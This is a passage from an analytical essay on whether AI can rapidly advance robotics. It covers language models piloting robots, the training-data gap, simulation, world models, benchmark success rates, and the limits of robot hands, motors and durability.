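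Anthropic's Project Fetch gives an unusually direct comparison with people. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided employees with no expertise in robotics into two teams and asked them to get a four-legged robot to retrieve a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In a sequel the next June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes, compared with 181 for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

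Those tasks consisted largely of connecting to the robot's sensors and writing software for it. When fetching the ball, people with some practice on a hand controller could nudge it gently back to the start, watching where it rolled and correcting as they went. Claude, which had to control the robot through programs, got it behind the ball but knocked the ball about with too little control. The human teams' own programs failed in the same way, so part of the difference may come from using programs instead of a hand controller. Still, Claude was far better than people at getting a robot ready to use and worse at the continuous correction that piloting requires. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do so with more time and better supporting software.

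Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested learning more directly. Nine language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

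Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Nearly every model failed to load a dishwasher, and the models put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts between them. When the testers used a breakable dish and warned the models that it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. Having a person steer the same simulated body through the same camera would show how much of the failure is due to the robot's hands. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores rose from 46.1 for the version of Astra released in September to 71.0 for its November successor.

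Longer jobs are much harder. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark published on 28 November 2026, tests complete workflows from real occupations, such as preparing a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the results for nine models in simulation. Fable 5.2 completed the most workflows, 5 of 16, when the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine completed any workflow when controlling a robot with a realistic body and two arms.

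Fable 5.2 did much better at separate steps with the scene already set up, completing 46 of 80. But if each step succeeded 57.5% of the time and the steps were independent, a five-step job would succeed only 6% of the time. Better recovery from mistakes would help a great deal, and people operating robots constantly recover from theirs. The difference between the grippers and the full robot comes from a separate problem. The models could often work out where a hand should go but could not get a jointed body to put it there.

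Results on real machines are more encouraging, though the tasks are simpler. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests with a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. On a task that involved selecting the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the robot from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* reports that three programmers at another company connected Astra to the steering and pedals of a Toyota Corolla. After a few attempts, Astra drove round a course of cones in a car park, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 never got past halfway.

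These results support part of the premise. General-purpose models can now do something useful with an unfamiliar machine after little practice, which few roboticists expected at the start of 2026. But they do not yet learn as people do. When Berman and colleagues gave models practice runs on a simple hallway course, all of them improved, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 finished once, even after twenty practice runs, by which point a person would know the way. Those were July's models, and Astra's scores since then suggest the failure may not be permanent.

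### Why so few people drive robots for a living

Few people have jobs controlling robots remotely, which is odd if existing robots can do so much under human control. Plenty of people would do this work for low wages from anywhere with an internet connection. They already have general intelligence, so critics conclude that the problem must be the robots' bodies. Other commenters in the LessWrong discussion say that affordable robots are fragile, slow and expensive to maintain, or that human workers are cheaper for many jobs.

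Supporters reply that needing an operator cancels out most of the benefit. A car is useful even if someone has to drive it, but a household robot that needs a full-time operator saves its owner little. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* partly accepts this but argues that robots will soon be independent enough for large-scale deployment under human supervision. The industry is also young, and *Request for Startups* lists software that it still needs, including better interfaces, ways to compensate for delays and tools for coordinating fleets.

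Current prices may also overstate what robot hardware would cost. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that robot makers spend heavily on algorithms and must recover that money from few sales. The price of a teleoperated robot is a better guide to what the hardware would cost in large volumes, though it also includes research on the controls.

Rough arithmetic helps show how strong the objection is. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If remote operators paid $3 an hour could work through the robot as fast as someone on site, it would still pay for itself in about seven weeks, and companies would be buying such robots in huge numbers. If they worked at a tenth of that speed, the robot would do $3 worth of work an hour, all of which would go to the operators' wages. A nearly free AI pilot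 working just as slowly would recover the robot's cost in about 14 months, if the robot lasted that long without expensive repairs.

So the scarcity of robot operators is good evidence that today's robots are much less productive than people, even when people control them. There could still be a large market for the same robots with AI pilots, but the AI would have to become far cheaper than Astra was in Robocurve's bottle test, and the robots would have to be durable. A pilot better than any person might also get more work out of the same robots, though how much more is unclear because no one has seen such a pilot.

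If AI pilots become good and cheap enough, they could spread faster than earlier robot software. Companies usually spend time adapting a robot's program to its particular body, but Isola points out that a general model running in a data centre could control many kinds of machine over the internet, with no new sensors or motors. A software update could put an ordinary factory arm under AI control, which would help most where hardware is already plentiful. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense.

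Humanoids are much scarcer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate about AI that could sustain itself without people, one participant leans towards thinking that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. But the participant grants that robots' thumbs may lack dexterity and their hands may lack feedback, and that the number of robots available would still matter even if the AI were good enough.

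## Can AI make up for robots' lack of training data?

Robots have no equivalent of the text that language models learn from. A robot policy's training data has to pair camera images with the right motor commands, and hardly anyone saved such pairs until companies began collecting them on purpose. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can operate robots with very little of this data, but they are worst at precise movement. The fast scenarios assume that AI researchers would get round the shortage. They could try several approaches, some of which need much more physical testing than others.

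### What the 100,000-year gap counts

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a Science Robotics editorial by Ken Goldberg of Berkeley (2025). Using a conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, Goldberg writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time.

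The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of robot operation. Many robots and human operators working in parallel had gathered it in less than a year. Goldberg says that at this rate a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. The figure emphasises how large the ratio is and is not a forecast. He accepts that large amounts of data will eventually produce such robots, and questions only how long that will take.

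Companies can gather data faster by running more robots. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would gather 2 million hours of experience daily. It would reach 100,000 robot-years, or about 877 million hours, in a little over 14 months. At the $30,000 a robot that Binder assumes, the fleet would cost $3 billion. If a person had to steer each robot, the labor would cost another $2.6 billion at $3 an hour, or $26 billion at $30 an hour. A company worth $10 trillion, like the one in *AI 2027*, could easily pay that. In 2025, it would have been harder to find 100,000 robots, because fewer humanoids than that had ever been made, and to find enough places where they could learn something new.

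Hours of data are a poor measure of what a robot could learn. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding arm does the same thing all day, so its thousandth hour adds almost nothing to the first. An hour of folding towels also covers much less than an hour of reading, which can span dozens of subjects. Even if robot data matched text in hours, robots might still have far too little to learn from.

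The number could also be much too high. A twenty-year-old who cooks, drives and repairs bicycles has had less than twenty years of practice at moving. The 100,000 years are the amount of data today's learning methods used to master language, and nobody knows how much they would need for movement. Results from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model suggest that variety in the data matters a great deal. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that π0.5 learned from data gathered in around 104 homes and performed almost as well in new homes as a version trained in them. That is a tiny sample of homes, though the task was tidying, which is one of the more forgiving household jobs.

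### Practice on real robots

A language model can learn mathematics by trial and error, and each failure wastes almost nothing. When a robot fails, time has been lost, someone has to put the objects back, and the robot may have broken a plate or its own gearbox. A heavy robot can also injure someone. Inference Magazine reports that Google built an "arm farm" where robots attempted problems day and night, and later closed it.

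Trial and error works better once a robot has some skill. RL-100, a training method from 2025, begins with human demonstrations and then improves the robot's skill through practice, using both stored data and the real machine. Robots trained this way completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks, and one ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. A perfect record over 1,000 attempts makes a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely for those tasks in those conditions. That is far better than most general robot policies, and it suggests that practice can make robots reliable if engineers are willing to train them separately for each task.

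Demonstrations by people remain the main source of data. Goldberg compares teleoperation to puppeteering, except that a computer records the exact position of every joint alongside the video. Each demonstration takes considerable skill and yields a few minutes of data. But a model that has already learned from a broad range of tasks needs surprisingly few demonstrations for each new one. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks it completed in Benjie Holson's challenge, the Humanoid Olympic Games. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a small version of Google DeepMind's model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

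Nine hours of demonstrations is not much for one valuable task, but ten thousand ordinary tasks would require ninety thousand hours, or about ten robot-years. A large company could collect that much data, but the robot would have practised each task only in particular settings. Physical Intelligence's robot opened one lockbox and one door with a key, and Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that it could open others.

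Goldberg prefers to put robots to work and use the data they collect to improve them. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sort packages in warehouses. Over four years they handled more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps remotely. Ambi used the data to improve its sorting and then to teach its robots to stack, which is a very different skill. Waymo's robotaxis similarly gather data as they carry passengers, and have progressed from driving on city streets to merging on motorways.

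Such a loop can start only if the first robots are useful enough to justify their cost. Goldberg argues for making them that useful with conventional engineering, in which people write out the geometry and physics of a movement and test each part of the program separately. Other roboticists have more faith in data alone, and The Robot Report describes a heated debate about this in the same journal among researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich.

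Automated AI researchers could help with nearly every part of this loop except the movement itself. Conventional robot engineering is largely careful programming, which AI already does well, so a large supply of AI engineers would make Goldberg's approach much cheaper to apply to a new job. AIs could also watch the recordings, work out why attempts failed and decide what the robots should practise next. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a version of this for a humanoid running a Gemini Robotics model. The robot's failures become new training examples, and after two rounds the humanoid performed almost perfectly on several tasks that require precise contact. But the humanoid still has to attempt each task in real time. However capable the AI training it is, one robot can attempt a one-minute task at most 1,440 times a day.

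### Learning from video of people

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of people doing things, according to Goldberg, including a lot of cooking and folding. To train a robot on this video, software has to find the hands and objects in each frame, reconstruct their movement in three dimensions from a flat picture, and translate that movement into commands for a robot whose hand has a different shape. The first two steps are too imprecise today for most work with the fingers. Goldberg calls accurate reconstruction a grand challenge for computer vision and does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

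Video also doesn't record force. A hand holding a glass looks almost the same whether it squeezes gently or hard, and a robot that copies only the position of the fingers may drop the glass or break it. A skilled observer can partly guess the force from how a sponge bends or a fingertip whitens, and a very capable AI might guess better, but the robot would still have to check the guess by touching things.

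Companies therefore pay people to wear cameras while they work. First-person video shows the hands up close, from roughly where a humanoid's cameras would be. *HuGe* (2026) describes training humanoids mainly on such recordings, with a smaller amount of robot data to adapt the result to the robot's body. ameliakmichael, who writes about AI on Substack, cites a navigation skill that Figure trained on first-person video without robot demonstrations. The robot learned where to go from the video, but it had already learned to walk through teleoperation and simulation. Figure also seems to have had the video recorded for this purpose, so the case is weak evidence about what robots could learn from YouTube videos.

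If AI could recover movements and forces from existing footage, robotics would gain thousands of years of varied experience. Most of the research on this method could happen on computers, since software can check its reconstructions against footage it has not seen or against recordings made with several cameras. This remedy would probably gain more than any other from a sudden jump in AI ability, but it is among the furthest from working.

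### Simulation and the physics of touch

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers usually build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, and a physics program calculates how everything moves. The policy trains in thousands of copies at once. Because the copy is never exact, engineers vary weight, friction and lighting at random between trials, so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that should include the real ones. They then try the policy on a physical robot, measure its errors, correct the simulation and repeat.

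The method works very well for flying, walking and even backflips. These movements depend mainly on the robot's mass and motors, which engineers can measure once, and on brief contact with ground that hardly moves. Small errors also rarely matter. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Handling objects is harder to simulate because when two hard surfaces meet, the force between them rises from zero to a large value over a tiny distance. Suppose a surface pushes back with 10 newtons for each tenth of a millimetre that a finger presses into it. If the simulation misplaces the surface by a tenth of a millimetre, the force is wrong by 10 newtons, about the weight of a kilogram. A real grasp involves many such contacts along edges and corners, and they appear and vanish as the object shifts.

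Friction adds a second source of error. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a glass can support a weight of at most twice the squeezing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. With a coefficient of 0.5, a squeeze of 4 newtons can support 4 newtons, so the glass stays put. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, the same squeeze can support only 2 newtons, and the glass slips. The true value depends on microscopic roughness, moisture and grease, and can change during a single grasp.

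Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a simulated box's position and orientation, but a towel can bend at thousands of points, touch itself and hide half its surface from the camera. Goldberg says researchers agree that physically accurate simulation of manipulation is a grand challenge. Simulations often look lifelike, so their errors are easy to miss until a real robot drops an object.

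An imperfect simulation can still be useful. Random variation in the simulation can teach a policy to grip hard enough to hold a wet glass, although the policy then handles everything more roughly. Google DeepMind now also uses AI to build simulations. For its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model, announced on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), the language model Gemini 4 Argon turned real camera footage of a scene into a detailed virtual copy and generated thousands of practice trials in it. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that DeepMind combined these trials with real demonstrations, and that Argon also helped researchers work out from video why a task had failed.

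This is an early form of what the fast scenarios describe, and it saves labour, since building a good virtual scene by hand can take days. A more capable AI could write better physics programs and infer an object's weight or stiffness from a few seconds of video of someone handling it. Somebody would still have to measure what no video shows, such as how a new rubber grips an oily bolt. Such measurements can be quick, and other simulations can reuse them. Better AI therefore seems likely to reduce the need for physical tests, but not to eliminate it.

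### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the current scene and an action. It learns this from recordings, so developers don't have to write equations for friction or the movement of cloth. They use world models to generate artificial training data, to let a robot compare the likely results of several actions before it moves, and to train policies that jointly predict the future and choose an action.

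Nvidia has used the first approach. Its Cosmos world models produced training data for GR00T N1, a policy that controls humanoid robots. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took about twenty times as much computation as training GR00T N1.

*Z-sight* (2026) tests the third approach. Its policy learns from both first-person human video and humanoid recordings, and it predicts how the space around the robot will change while it plans its movements. It came first or tied for first on 11 of 12 humanoid tasks. Its lead was largest on tasks that combine walking, bending and contact, such as picking up an object while moving between tables, where it succeeded 84.4% of the time against 38.9% for a competing model. When the researchers moved the targets to random positions, policies that predicted only actions did much worse, while predicting changes in the surrounding space helped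 *Z-sight* continue the tasks. The tests on a physical humanoid can show that the method works, but ten trials per task are too few to establish how dependable it is.

Inference Magazine expected world models to help more with planning and coarse movement than with fine control of the fingers. Its example was Genie 2, a DeepMind model that learned from video games and could keep a three-dimensional scene consistent for up to a minute. World models have improved since then, but video still doesn't record force, so a model trained only on video may predict a grasp that looks convincing but would fail in reality. Recordings of touch could help, and DeepMind has added 5,000 hours of them to the training of Gemini Robotics 2.5.

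Researchers build world models with the same methods as other large neural networks, and they can measure most of their progress by comparing the models' predictions with recordings. Automated AI researchers could therefore speed up this work about as much as they speed up AI research in general. Recordings of unusual contacts and failures would still have to come from robots or from people wearing sensors.

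### What trained robots can do now

Most leading robotics companies now start with a broadly trained model and then train it further for each task. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison that covered 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly every task. Something similar happened with language models in the late 2010s.

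Success rates vary widely with the task. The figures in the table come from Rivière and Denain, Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), and two papers on new policies, *TAO-DA* (2026) and *EATR-Stereo* (2026).

| System | Task | Attempts, where reported | Success |
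|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | over 850 | 99.4% |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts and shorts | – | 95% |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding harder items such as jeans | – | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Unscrewing a light bulb | – | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Screwing in a light bulb | – | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Sealing a ziplock bag | – | 40% |
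| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz | – | 96% |
| TAO-DA | One-armed tasks, average | 20 per condition | 88.4% |
| EATR-Stereo | Walking to a bottle, grasping it and finishing the job | 20 | 60% |

The two light-bulb results show how much contact matters. Both tasks use the same hand and bulb, but to screw the bulb in, the robot must first line up the threads. When the robot unscrews the bulb, the threads are already lined up and guide the bulb out.

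Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laying them in trays in the order each car needed. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved markedly with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved into the factories. But this was a single task in a setting that hardly changes. At a 96% success rate, a robot that makes 1,000 attempts in a shift fails 40 times, although it can correct some of its own mistakes. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things.

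The figures in the research papers are less certain than they look because the tests were small. EATR-Stereo's robot succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A more informative result from the same test is that the robot completed 90% of the stages when the bottle stood where it had in the training demonstrations, and 70% when it stood somewhere new. TAO-DA, which learned from 9,080 demonstrations, beat Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by eight percentage points on one-armed tasks, but 20 trials per condition are too few to be sure of that difference.

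Progress is nevertheless fast. DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often than the previous version, depending on the task, and works 20% to 30% faster. *The One Nine Thesis*, by the blogger jacobrintamaki, predicted that robots would handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026 because so many sources of data are now available. That looks at least a year too optimistic, since even doubling the previous version's score on the ziplock task would only raise it to 80%.

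### How much more data, and how much less

Researchers can forecast how much language models will improve with more data because the models' error falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A common form is error = A / D^α, where D is the amount of data and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. Researchers have fitted similar curves to particular robot tasks, but ameliakmichael notes that robotics has no standard scaling laws.

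The amount of data robots need depends heavily on the missing exponent. If α were 0.3, halving the error rate would take about ten times as much data, and going from 96% success to 99%, which means cutting errors to a quarter, would take about a hundred times as much. If α were 0.6, going from 96% to 99% would take only about ten times as much. A forecast based on the number of robots in service can therefore be far off even if it gets that number right.

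Better learning algorithms let robots learn more from each hour of experience. In image recognition, newer methods need less data and less computation than older ones did to reach the same accuracy. The automated AI researchers Aschenbrenner predicts might be good at inventing such algorithms, but Inference Magazine objects that they would have to test them on real robots.

To tell with reasonable confidence whether a change has raised a robot's success rate from 96% to 97%, researchers need about 5,300 attempts with each version. At a minute per attempt, each version would take one robot 88 hours, or a hundred robots less than an hour. A large laboratory could therefore test a single idea quickly, but a thousand ideas would occupy the same hundred robots for more than a month, so a large group of AI researchers would soon have to wait for robots. They could discard most ideas in simulation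 first, and large improvements need far fewer trials to detect. Physical testing limits how many ideas researchers can try, but on these figures it is more likely to delay the work by months than by decades.

Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle than data. Epoch AI estimated the training computation of 26 models that researchers had tested on real manipulation tasks, then fitted a trend to the 14 leading ones. In August 2025, the trend for robot models was at about 1% of the computation used by the largest AI models of any kind, a level the largest models had passed in September 2022. This comparison overstates the computation used for robotics itself, because Epoch included the training of any language or vision model that a robot policy builds on. The largest training run it found for robotics alone used about one five-thousandth as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. The survey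 omits Gemini Robotics because Epoch could not estimate its computation reliably.

Several of the companies in the survey train far larger models for other purposes, so they could have used more computation for robotics if it had seemed worthwhile. Epoch infers that data, and perhaps hardware, is holding them back. The computation figures cannot show which, so the evidence for data in particular comes from robotics experts and public commentary. Robotics models may also use less computation because a policy has to be small enough to react in time.

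If a lack of data is holding robots back, solving that problem could have sudden effects. Companies could increase the computation for robot models a hundredfold using data centres they already own. Epoch calls this a compute overhang. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, also thinks the data constraint could shift quickly as robots spread and simulation improves. It lists how much computation simulation will require as an open question.

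Ameliakmichael argues that robotics has so far gained little from each new general-purpose model because the small language and vision models inside robot policies were already good enough at recognising objects and following instructions. Above some threshold of ability, though, a general model might produce realistic simulations or extract movements from old video, and so bypass the slow collection of robot data. Forecasts based on the current rate of collection would then underestimate progress. The main reason for doubt, which Ameliakmichael also gives, is that coding agents have transformed neighbouring fields but have not yet dramatically sped up robotics. Argon's work on Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a first sign that this may be changing, although DeepMind still combined the simulated trials with demonstrations on real robots.

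## Are robot bodies good enough?

A robot's body limits what more data and better control can achieve. Inference Magazine disputes Aschenbrenner's view that robot hardware is nearly solved, but both could be partly right, because different jobs require very different physical abilities. For example, a robot that can't find a key in a pocket may still be able to help build a power station.

### The case from touch

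Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robot vacuum cleaners and factory robots, makes the best-known case against today's humanoids. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that they could take over people's manual jobs within decades and do them just as well for less money.

His argument starts with the human sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some register shape and texture, and others pick up the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long, failing several times to pick up a match and fumbling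 with the one she got. She could still see and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

Brooks argues that neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text from data that engineers had already put into a suitable form. Speech systems use signal processing that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of a voice that listeners need. Image networks borrow their structure from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and writing is a way of recording language. People have no comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train humanoids on video of people working, are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. A typical policy turns current sensor readings into an immediate movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

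The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life and still lit the match. A reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Someone without touch cannot reach into the inner pocket of a bag, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one.

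Robots have since partly tested the essay's argument, which used Benjie Holson's household tasks to illustrate the dexterity that humanoids would need. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks replied that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all. Physical Intelligence's robots then did most of the tasks with only cameras and simple grippers. Holson explained to Scientific American that a camera on the wrist is close enough to the fingers to show how their rubber surfaces and the object deform, which lets the robot judge the force. While the robot spread peanut butter, the camera showed the knife bending and the bread flattening.

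So vision can replace touch more often than either roboticist expected, at least when a camera can see the contact. The robot still failed nearly half the time, and nobody has shown how cameras would help inside a pocket. Touch data is becoming less scarce. Google DeepMind has 5,000 hours of recordings, though that is tiny compared with the world's video.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, even if it improves markedly. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept an older forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He bases his forecasts on decades of watching human researchers, so they are a less reliable guide to a world in which millions of AIs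 do the research.

### Robots that fall

Brooks also objects that full-size walking humanoids are dangerous to people nearby. When a humanoid starts to tip over, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover its balance. If it falls anyway, the legs swing fast and hit whatever is in the way. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so it needs at least eight times the energy to make the same movements. Because it also falls from twice the height, its fall releases sixteen times the energy. Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size one that is walking.

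Industrial robots have a red emergency-stop button that cuts power to the motors, but this doesn't solve the problem for a balancing robot, which collapses without power. For Baxter, an earlier robot with two arms and no legs, Brooks's company designed a circuit that turned the unpowered motors into brakes, so that an arm could not drop onto someone. He thinks something similar may be possible for walking robots but that someone still has to invent it. Lighter robots are safer, but they can't carry much.

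This is a serious obstacle to humanoids in homes and hospitals, but a smaller one in industry, where factories already fence off their robots. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who apparently works at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, calls 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial humanoid that can safely leave its enclosure, which would mean late 2027. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base, but wheels suit factory floors better than muddy building sites. The danger would also be greatest early in an industrial explosion, when people and robots build factories together in the fast scenarios.

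### Why motors make poor muscles

Fingers need a strong turning force, or torque, at low speed, but electric motors are better at spinning fast with little torque. Smaller motors also deliver less torque per kilogram, which is called torque density. If every dimension of a motor halves, its weight falls to an eighth and its torque to about an eleventh, assuming equally strong magnets and cooling through the motor's surface. Torque depends on the current per centimetre of the motor's rim, the rim's area and its distance from the axis, and all three are smaller in a small motor. The human body avoids part of this problem by keeping its strongest finger muscles in the forearm, where there is more room, and pulling on the fingers through tendons.

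Engineers usually make up for the lack of torque with gears. With a 100-to-1 gearbox, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the torque at the joint is 100 times the motor's, apart from friction. But the gearbox also makes the joint much harder to push. To speed up the joint, the motor has to speed up 100 times as much, which takes 100 times the torque at the motor, and the gearbox multiplies that torque by 100 again at the joint. The motor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, is therefore multiplied by 10,000 at the joint. In general, it is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio.

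For example, the spinning part of a small motor might weigh 20 grams and have a radius of one centimetre. Behind a 100-to-1 gearbox, it is 10,000 times as hard to speed up or slow down from the joint's side, the same as a one-kilogram weight ten centimetres from the joint. If a finger with that motor bumps into a table, the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in the gears also masks small forces, so the robot can't use the motor to sense a light touch. *Antagonistic Bowden-Cable Actuation of a Lightweight Robotic Hand* (2025) warns that high gear ratios make hands less able to give way on contact and less safe in a collision.

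With less gearing, the motor must supply more of the torque itself, which produces heat. Torque is proportional to current, but heat is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A motor heats up even when it is holding a box still. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot with little gearing that moves quickly but tends to overheat under steady loads. Its software intervenes when a motor passes 80 °C. The designers chose not to prioritise active cooling, so better engineering could probably reduce the problem.

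Arms have room for bigger motors. *RAIPAL* (2026) compares how long a humanoid arm can hold a load before it overheats with how long a human arm can hold one before it tires. The robot's joints lasted longer across most of the range. This result and the strength of ordinary industrial arms suggest that Aschenbrenner is close to right about arms.

Hands are harder because everything has to fit into so little space. *Doing More with Less* (Shin and Jung, 2026) describes the main options. Motors in the fingers can control each joint separately, but they are small, weak and prone to overheating. Motors in the palm or forearm can be larger and pull on the fingers through cables, but cables stretch and go slack, which makes precise control difficult. Rigid links are stronger than cables, but they take up space and their leverage changes as the finger bends. Researchers are also developing artificial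 muscles and motors that need no gearbox.

### Human and robot hands in 2026

Even so, hands have improved a great deal. In April 2025, Inference Magazine cited two well-known robot hands that could carry 4 and 9 kilograms, compared with at least 20 for an average man's hand. *A fully articulated humanoid dexterous hand with human-level joint structure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Torch-Hand, which lifted a 40-kilogram dumbbell, pulled a nail out of a board with a claw hammer, and threaded a 0.35-millimetre line through a 0.5-millimetre needle eye. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes another new hand, which can bend its fingers backwards and hold objects against the back of the hand.

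| Hand | Independent movements | Force | Examples of what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | more than 20 | grip of over 400 newtons | identify an unseen object by feel |
| Torch-Hand | 21 | up to 65 newtons per finger, grip of over 100 | all 33 grasps in a standard list, threading a needle |
| Tendon-driven hand | 17 | up to 29 newtons at a fingertip | all 33 grasps, on both sides of the hand |
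| Shin and Jung's hand | 5 | 12 newtons at a fingertip, averaged over a minute | plugging in a phone, tying a cord |

Torch-Hand can lift a heavy weight without an equally strong grip because screws drive its fingers. When the motors stop, the screws lock, so the fingers can hold the weight without using power or producing heat. But a locked screw passes almost no force from the finger back to the motor, so the motors provide little information about what the fingers touch. Li and colleagues have not yet added touch sensors, and they still need to test the hand's durability.

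The forces in the table are only roughly comparable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 33 hands and 113 methods for training them, found that "fingertip force" refers to six different measurements. Most published specifications come from the manufacturers, and nobody else has checked them. None of the experiments in the 113 method papers used any of the nine hands announced by companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X. Claims that these companies' hands nearly match human hands therefore rest mostly on announcements and videos.

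Robots lag further behind in touch than in strength. Only 8 of the 113 methods used touch sensors on a physical robot. Cost is not the main reason, since one fingertip sensor costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand. A more advanced sensor, which isn't for sale, has millions of sensing points and can detect forces of around a thousandth of a newton. Abuelsamen finds that policies have hardly kept up with the sensors, and that most use touch only to detect contact. Even so, one of these policies could rotate objects in a robot's hand with 16 on-off sensors and no camera. So some of what Brooks thinks robot bodies lack is missing from their software and training data, where more AI researchers would help most.

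Durability may be the bigger hardware problem. In an endurance test of ORCA, an inexpensive research hand, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires in three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. At one grasp every ten seconds, the skin would last 6 to 11 hours and the wires 13 to 19. The rest of the hand lasted about ten times as long. Human skin withstands similar wear for decades because it replaces itself.

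Factories need machines that last much longer than that. Brooks mentions a Sawyer arm from his former company that had logged 35,236 hours, about four years of continuous operation, when its owner shut it down in late 2025. Many industrial arms use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks thinks nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lived enough to replace it.

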